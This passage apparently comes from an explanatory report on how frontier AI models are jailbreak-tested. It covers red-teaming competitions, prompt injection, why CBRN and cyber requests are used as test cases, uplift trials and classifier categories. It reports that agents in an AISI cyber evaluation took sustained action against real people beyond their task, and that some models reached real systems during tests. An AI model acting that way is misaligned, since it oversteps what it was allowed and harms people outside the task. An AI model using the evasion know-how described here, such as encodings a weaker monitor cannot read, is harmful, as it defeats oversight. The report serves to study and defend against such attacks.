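Reasoning alone does not cause the effect, since better-protected reasoning models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop in the probe's estimate of refusal, and in some it rose towards the end. But in the affected models, cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. The researchers trained the probe on the final token of ordinary refusals and answers, then applied it throughout the reasoning. A high reading halfway through therefore shows that the activations resemble those before a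 refusal, which is weaker evidence than an actual refusal.

Results from commercial models are also mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AISI. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Transfer between models

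The same causes could also explain why some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, since developers use similar pretraining data and refusal training methods. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that text generated automatically to defeat some models' refusals could also work on others. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues, citing later work, described transfer from open models to closed ones as unclear.

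In the more recent Gray Swan competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while working as agents in 44 simulated settings. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had worked on more robust models tended to transfer best. The same attacks often worked on models from the same developer, so a tester who finds a jailbreak in one model has good reason to try it on that developer's other models first.

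Most of the attacks suited only one model and one goal, but some could be reused with small changes. One template caused violations for 58% of the tested goals on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and for 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. These goals ranged from leaking private records to making illegal purchases.

The competition is imperfect evidence about refusal training because many of the attacks were prompt injections planted in data that the agent read. These injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

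### Capability and robustness

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks, although smarter models should understand better what a user is trying to do. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the Gray Swan competition. The R² was 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The trend is slightly positive, as Davies points out, but much too weak to predict how well a given model will resist attack. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed considerably in robustness.

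The figure has several limitations. GPQA measures only one kind of ability, the attacks include prompt injections, and the organisers had collected many of the attacks by targeting the same models. The models also came from companies that put very different amounts of work into safeguards, so comparing them cannot show what would happen if one developer made its model more capable and kept its safety work the same.

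AISI attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort developers put into their defences. Its experts took about 10 minutes to produce a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Davies credits targeted work on classifiers and additional training for gains of this size. Some of the added defences cover only biology, which helps explain why the same model can be much harder to jailbreak on biology than on other topics, even if its refusals share a mechanism.

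A model's greater capability can even help an attacker. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or an attacker can use an ability that the model has and the safeguard lacks. AISI's example is a conversation in a language or encoding that the model can interpret but a weaker monitoring model cannot.

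## Why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests are the standard test

Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks with requests about CBRN weapons. They could use requests about burglary or fraud, which are far safer to handle, because refusals on different topics seem to share a mechanism. The usual reasons for choosing CBRN are the scale of the possible harm, the amount of help a non-expert would need, broad agreement on what a model should refuse, the availability of experts to grade answers, and developers' safety policies. Most of these reasons are stronger for biological weapons than for the other three kinds.

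### The scale of the harm and the number of steps

A developer that can defend only a few topics strongly has reason to start with biological and chemical weapons because of the scale of harm they could cause. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked biology experts to consider events considerably worse than COVID-19. For chemistry, it asked about attacks with more than 3,000 casualties, which would exceed the worst known terrorist attacks.

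The argument from scale also depends on how much a jailbreak raises the chance of an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that it adds one chance in 100,000 per year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary crimes cause. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Nobody has measured the real probability well. Researchers are trying to narrow it down by studying uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

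The second reason explains why testers look for universal jailbreaks in particular. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes behind these weapons as knowledge-intensive, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. After consulting specialists from SecureBio, Deloitte and elsewhere, the company concluded that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. It therefore does not design its strongest safeguards to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. Anthropic says these safeguards also do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks. The company worries most about methods that get detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to "the majority of questions within a domain", according to a companion report. That is a looser requirement than the "vast majority" in Sharma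 and colleagues' definition.

### Agreement on refusals and on grading

Almost every country has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and few people think a chatbot should explain to strangers how to make them. People disagree much more about requests concerning drugs, sex or politics. When a tester gets a model to help with a weapon, therefore, few people will dispute that the model should have refused.

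This agreement covers only a core of requests. To train its classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and a middle group that may be permissible but is relevant to weapons. Most disputes are about the middle group. Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent Fable 5 users to a weaker model, and Anthropic later relaxed the filters responsible.

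Real cases can be just as hard to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder describes five cases and treats it as a separate question whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme. A fair test of jailbreaks should therefore draw on the agreed core of harmful requests, but those are also the most dangerous to write down and share.

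Answers to these requests are easier to grade than answers involving a harm such as political manipulation, because virologists and chemical defence specialists can judge whether a plan would work. Anthropic's experts rate uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). They also rate the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3.

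Experts do not always agree, however. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic reported in September 2026, two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In the April tests, several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. A single expert's rating is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak produced useful help, and a detailed checklist agreed in advance is better. Automated grading has problems too. Anthropic plans to drop one DNA-design test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

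### Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks

Biology gets the most attention because an infectious agent can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. The equipment and knowledge also have many legitimate uses, so they are much more widely available than the materials for a nuclear weapon. The classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 covered only biological weapons. The company believed these weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk", according to a footnote quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic also uses its form for outside reports, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, to ask for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats.

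Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so the harm is limited by how much an attacker can make and deliver. Developers still test for them, but with fewer people. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used two chemical defence experts, compared with more than a dozen in its biology exercise. The company monitors conversations for chemical risks but blocks only high-priority weapons content with no legitimate use. Other chemical-risk content overlaps so much with ordinary industrial chemistry that blocking it would probably cause many false positives.

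Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They would probably cause contamination and fear more than deaths. The main obstacle to building one is getting the material, which governments license and track, and a language model can do little to help someone get it. Anthropic's 2025 capability threshold covered all four kinds of weapon, but its two current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. Readers of a "CBRN" result should therefore check how many of its questions, if any, were radiological.

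Nuclear weapons could cause enormous harm, but they need materials that states guard closely, so a lone novice is a less plausible threat. Companies also find it hard to test models on nuclear requests, because US law classifies most information about nuclear weapon design and a developer cannot simply hire experts to write questions and reference answers. Anthropic said in a press release, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), that the sensitivity of the information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone".

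Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top secret environment.

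The partners then built a classifier to separate concerning nuclear conversations from harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators and checked the classifier's decisions on test prompts. This let Anthropic use the agency's judgement without writing a nuclear answer key itself. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and has since run the classifier on real traffic. The 96% figure comes from just over 300 synthetic prompts, so it does not show how well the classifier would detect deliberately disguised requests.

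### How capability thresholds lead to jailbreak tests

Because of these worries, developers' policies require testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach defined levels of capability. In 2025, the relevant threshold was the ability to give people with only a basic technical education substantial help in making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons. Models that reach it need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability". Anthropic considered universal jailbreaks the main way such attempts would succeed, so it focused its classifiers, red-teaming and bounty programme on them.

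Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests. Anthropic had not established that it had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule that out. The safeguards are therefore not evidence that the model could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The lower of the two current thresholds, CB-1, covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and the higher, CB-2, covers novel weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1.

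The CB-2 threshold has changed as models have improved. In April 2026 it referred to significant help for threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, in making weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help", and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. Under the September version, the test is whether a model can functionally substitute for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

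In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is close to the wording of the threshold Anthropic had just replaced, so comparing two determinations requires knowing which version applied to each. Anthropic has since changed the policy again, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4. After the release of Mythos 5.1, the outside group MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 decision and called for independent risk assessments, new tests developed with third parties, and larger human trials.

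OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has worked in a similar way. In its 2025 version, a model had "High" biological and chemical capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI could release such a model only with strong enough safeguards. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was the first product OpenAI treated as High, which the company also described as a precaution. OpenAI's biology bounties test whether people can bypass the safeguards required at that level.

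Public rules now reinforce these policies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Their safeguards are also expected to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking.

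California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lets developers choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards, and does not prescribe a jailbreak test. Anthropic lists the law and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

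These policies explain why CBRN tests are now standard, but they add little to the case for choosing CBRN. Developers and lawmakers relied on mostly the same experts and worried about the same scenarios, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that the risk is large.

### What models add to planning

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must identify all the true ones. Experts could spend 15 to 30 minutes on a question and use any resources except AI and colleagues, but their average score was 0.221. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September 2026. A model can therefore have expert-level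 knowledge, but the test does not measure what a person could do with that knowledge.

Developers' planning trials address this question more directly. In the April 2026 trial, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Six participants had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview.

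The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. But Anthropic had set the threshold for notable capability at an average below 1.8. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The groups were small, so the exact differences between models are uncertain.

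A second trial gave ten biologists 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and noted that the model sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. But experts working with the model consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. This suggests that the model helps skilled people most, which is a problem for tests designed around novices.

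In September, Anthropic reported a defensive exercise in which teams planned how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Two teams included plant disease specialists, three had general microbiologists, and every team had an expert in using language models. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because every team used it.

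Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic used what people could have done with the tools available in 2023, because it wanted a baseline from before models became so capable. In most independent trials, the comparison group uses today's internet with AI blocked. An assessor who wants to know what a new jailbreak adds might instead compare it with the other models people can already use, and would often find less uplift.

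### Novices at a computer and in the laboratory

Two studies of novices, both published in February 2026, reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

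Almost 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. This suggests an attacker may not need a jailbreak to get much of the background knowledge. However, the essay *Novice Uplift?* argues that only one of the eight task sets plausibly posed a dual-use risk and that the others were too benign to reveal much about weapons. The models may have answered because the requests were harmless. For the riskier set, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the difference AI could make.

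The essay also recommends testing whether someone could split a project among several models and reassemble the answers into something dangerous. A test of universal jailbreaks on a single model would miss this.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks.

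| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only nine people finished all the core tasks, so the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but no effect was still plausible. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest advantage, if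 any, and did not turn most of them into competent virologists.

The researchers had arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, so the weak result was not due to classifiers. The result also roughly indicates what an attacker who had bypassed a developer's classifiers in mid-2025 might have gained.

### Are hands-on skill and materials the real barrier?

People who doubt the CBRN focus can point to the laboratory trial. Both groups could find plenty of written instructions, yet more than 90% of each failed to finish. The usual explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. If that lack is what stops most attackers, a jailbreak that provides text may change little.

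Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge this explanation with a new analysis of the trial's transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to select the right materials on a computer before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory. This made a lack of manual skill look like the main problem. But many had requested several materials and used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's final attempt and found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

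The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, who would then have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. Still, much of the failure happened in a step that a better model could do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. Only a repeat of the laboratory trial could show how much that improves the results.

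Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 US degrees awarded in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year.

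The laboratory trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But very few people completed the whole sequence, so a novice who can learn each technique may still be unable to combine them. iGEM students and biology graduates also usually have teachers and colleagues, which a lone attacker may not have.

An attacker would also have to obtain materials, an obstacle the trial removed by giving every participant a fully equipped laboratory. This made the task easier than it would be for an attacker, but the eight-week limit and the ban on outside help made it harder. Anthropic acknowledges that practical knowledge and the difficulty of acquiring materials are hard to quantify, and says it is supporting longer studies.

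The skills objection also applies less to trained attackers. The people Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were scientists, who already have some of the hands-on skills that novices lack and may have access to a laboratory. A model could help them mainly with planning, where the evidence of uplift is stronger. The objection is therefore a better argument against treating a novice as the typical attacker than against protecting biological knowledge.

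### Less protection for commoner harms

Concentrating on CBRN can leave other topics with weaker defences. ASL-3's deployment measures do not address harms outside CBRN, and in AISI's test of one model, finding a jailbreak took five hours for biology but ten minutes for other harms. A model can pass every biology test and still help with fraud, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, which already hurt many people.

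There are some good reasons to treat these harms differently. Someone writing a fraudulent email needs only one convincing message and can get it from many models, so blocking a reusable jailbreak on one service would achieve less. Large-scale fraud also leaves a pattern that account monitoring can detect. False positives from strict classifiers would affect many more people, even at a low rate, because ordinary conversations about money, relationships or distress greatly outnumber those about growing viruses.

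None of this explains why other topics should be thirty times quicker to jailbreak. Developers could use the same classifier methods for at least the worst non-CBRN requests, with thresholds suited to each. Until they do, a strong CBRN result is evidence about a model's most heavily defended area and should not be read as a rating of its overall safety.

### Keeping the test questions secret

A good set of CBRN questions is hazardous because it shows which steps experts consider difficult and important, and model answers are more hazardous still. For this reason, Anthropic keeps the details of its main threat scenarios private and publishes scores and general findings from its trials instead of the plans participants wrote.

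Researchers can also test the relevant skills on something harmless. Hong and colleagues used a safe virus, and Anthropic used an exercise on protecting crops to test whether a model could make up for missing expertise, without asking anyone to plan an attack. Anthropic used synthetic prompts for the nuclear classifier to protect users' privacy, which also avoided passing real conversations to the government. Harmless substitutes are less suitable for testing jailbreaks because a model has little reason to refuse them, so testers need at least some requests that a safeguard should block.

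Secrecy also keeps the results meaningful. If questions or answers appear online, a model may learn them during training and seem more capable than it is. A developer could also train a model to refuse those exact questions, which would make its safeguards look stronger without blocking similar requests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. They gave each test a code name and kept the unpublished answers from the staff who worked with participants. Anthropic uses unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics for some of its biological design tests, so a model cannot have seen the answers.

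When the questions are kept secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they were hard, realistic or central to a threat. Two developers may both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even though one used much easier questions. A trusted third party could hold a common set of questions and run it on several models under the same conditions. Without such an arrangement, developers can still disclose the number of questions, how they divide among the four kinds of weapon, who wrote and graded them, and how well a helpful-only model answers them, without revealing the questions themselves.

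## Why cyber requests joined the test, and why they are harder to judge

Cyberattack requests became a regular part of jailbreak testing in 2026, as models began to complete whole simulated attacks without human help. Testers can often grade these answers more easily than answers about pathogens, because they can run a program and see what it does. Deciding which requests a model should have refused is harder, since security professionals ask for much the same help as attackers.

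### What models could do by the end of 2026

AISI measures a model's hacking skill in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must link many such steps.

AISI has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (figuring out how a finished program works). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a later AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4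 and Claude Opus 4.7 were well behind, at 52.4% and 48.6%.

The first range that any model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten runs. These gains came without a new model release, so a test report should record which version it covers.

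Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network because nobody was defending them and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. But AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and expects that the models would have done better with more.

AISI also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

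AISI has since built harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Of the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models built and repaired their own tools during the runs, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

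Zero Energy still had no security team watching it, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result indicates what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak that removed every safeguard without making the model less capable, though many jailbreaks do reduce capability.

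Irregular, a company that tests models' cyberattack skills, sets challenges using real products with their normal defences in place. In its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of 197 such challenges, but each success meant breaking into a current, commonly used system, and some relied on unreported flaws. One flaw was in a popular database server, and Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would typically need several days to find and exploit it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in capability, but still no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

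That last finding is relevant to how OpenAI rates its models. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models "High", one level lower. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular's result for GPT-6 Astra is evidence against a Critical rating for that model, at least on the first condition. Both findings can be right, because a simulated company network and a single hardened product are different kinds of target.

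### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using software originally built for red-teaming, which lets a model run hacking tools by itself (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC found that they worked faster and more cheaply, and searched more thoroughly, than people without such software. But it also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now because they are noisy.

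Attacks that use AI can rise without a rise in successful attacks overall, since criminals may simply be changing their tools. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's tone changed after the Zero Energy test, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC wrote that post in response to what models can do in a test, whereas its November warning described what attackers were already doing.

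The NCSC attributes much of the November rise to cheap AI, both from capable open models and from people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Resistance to jailbreaks matters for resold access, because a reseller's customers still have to get past the commercial developer's safeguards. Those safeguards do nothing against attackers who use open models.

### How cyber requests differ from CBRN requests

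Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for help making a nerve agent, but thousands of professionals break into computer systems with the owner's permission. A company may hire a penetration tester to get into its network, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next, as a criminal would. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a model usually can't verify either.

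This makes test requests hard to choose. CBRN testers can draw on a core of requests that almost everyone agrees a model should refuse, but cyber testers who did the same would leave out much of what attackers do. If they include more disputed requests, they can't interpret the results without knowing the developer's rules. Suppose a tester falsely claims to have a client's permission and the model helps. The tester has found a jailbreak unless the developer meant the model to trust such claims, in which case the safeguards worked as intended and the policy needs changing.

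Cyberattacks also differ because the model can act as well as advise. In Anthropic's biology trials, participants produced written plans that someone would still have had to carry out in a laboratory. An AI agent with network access can run the attack itself, so the argument that attackers lack hands-on skill is much weaker.

It also makes testing dangerous. AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work that autumn: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. Models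 from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Testing a cyber jailbreak on an agent therefore requires an isolated network, unlike testing that only involves reading a model's answers about chemistry.

Testers can often check cyber answers by running them. They can see whether an exploit gets into the target system, and a flag hidden there can show whether the model reached its goal. In biology, Anthropic has to pay experts to look for errors in a protocol that nobody will carry out. But running code shows only whether the model's help was useful, not whether the model should have refused to give it.

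Attackers can run the code too, so they can often tell when an answer has failed and try again, which makes an unreliable model more useful to them. Mythos Preview originally succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones. At that rate, five independent runs would have an 83% chance of at least one success. At GPT-5.5's rate of two in ten, the chance would be 67%. Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates well, and against a real company a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones less likely to work. Still, testers should be wary of dismissing a cyber jailbreak just because it works only some of the time.

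The baseline for measuring uplift also changes faster in cyber. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

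How much a jailbreak adds also depends on what attackers can do with other models. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found in Irregular's tests, so a jailbreak of the newer model would have added little for an attacker who could jailbreak the older one. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier cites an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well as GPT-5.5 and Mythos but needed more help from the person prompting it.

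Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most for the baseline because an attacker can remove their safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In one analysis, AISI warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, one open-weight model had reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A cyber jailbreak that exposed a rare ability in June could therefore have given attackers little extra help by the end of the year, so assessors should date their severity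 ratings and name the models they compared.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories. The table gives one example of each.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware that locks a company's files | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
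| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that a public website runs | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Installing a security update | Allow, and treat any block as a false positive |

The prohibited category covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or could do very great harm. Defenders also regularly do some of these things. For example, a security team may try to evade its own antivirus software to test it, but Anthropic prohibits this because real attackers do it so often. Small differences in purpose can also move a request across the whole scale, from benign (taking malware apart to understand it) to prohibited (debugging it).

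Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic treats it as low-risk dual use if other models or tools can already find the flaw, and as high-risk dual use if they can't easily find it. It argues that published reports of flaws help the people who repair software more than the people who attack it. But this rule is hard to apply, because the classifier has to judge a request to search code before anyone knows what the search will find. The boundary between the two categories also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. If every developer permits whatever its rivals permit, the least cautious developer effectively sets the limit for all of them.

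Anthropic treats exploits more strictly and blocks their automatic generation, partly because attackers can work backwards from a public fix to the flaw it repairs. Irregular saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this in a test. The model found a fix that developers had added to a program's public source code 55 minutes before the test began. It had a working exploit five hours after the fix appeared, and the repaired version reached users four days later.

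The cyber classifiers don't cover some activities that people might call cyber misuse, including cheating in games, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers block some of these. Anthropic also doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cyber risk, and the company publishes that prompt anyway. A tester should check these exclusions before reporting an answer as a cyber jailbreak.

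### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls its safety margin. Low-risk requests make up much of this margin.

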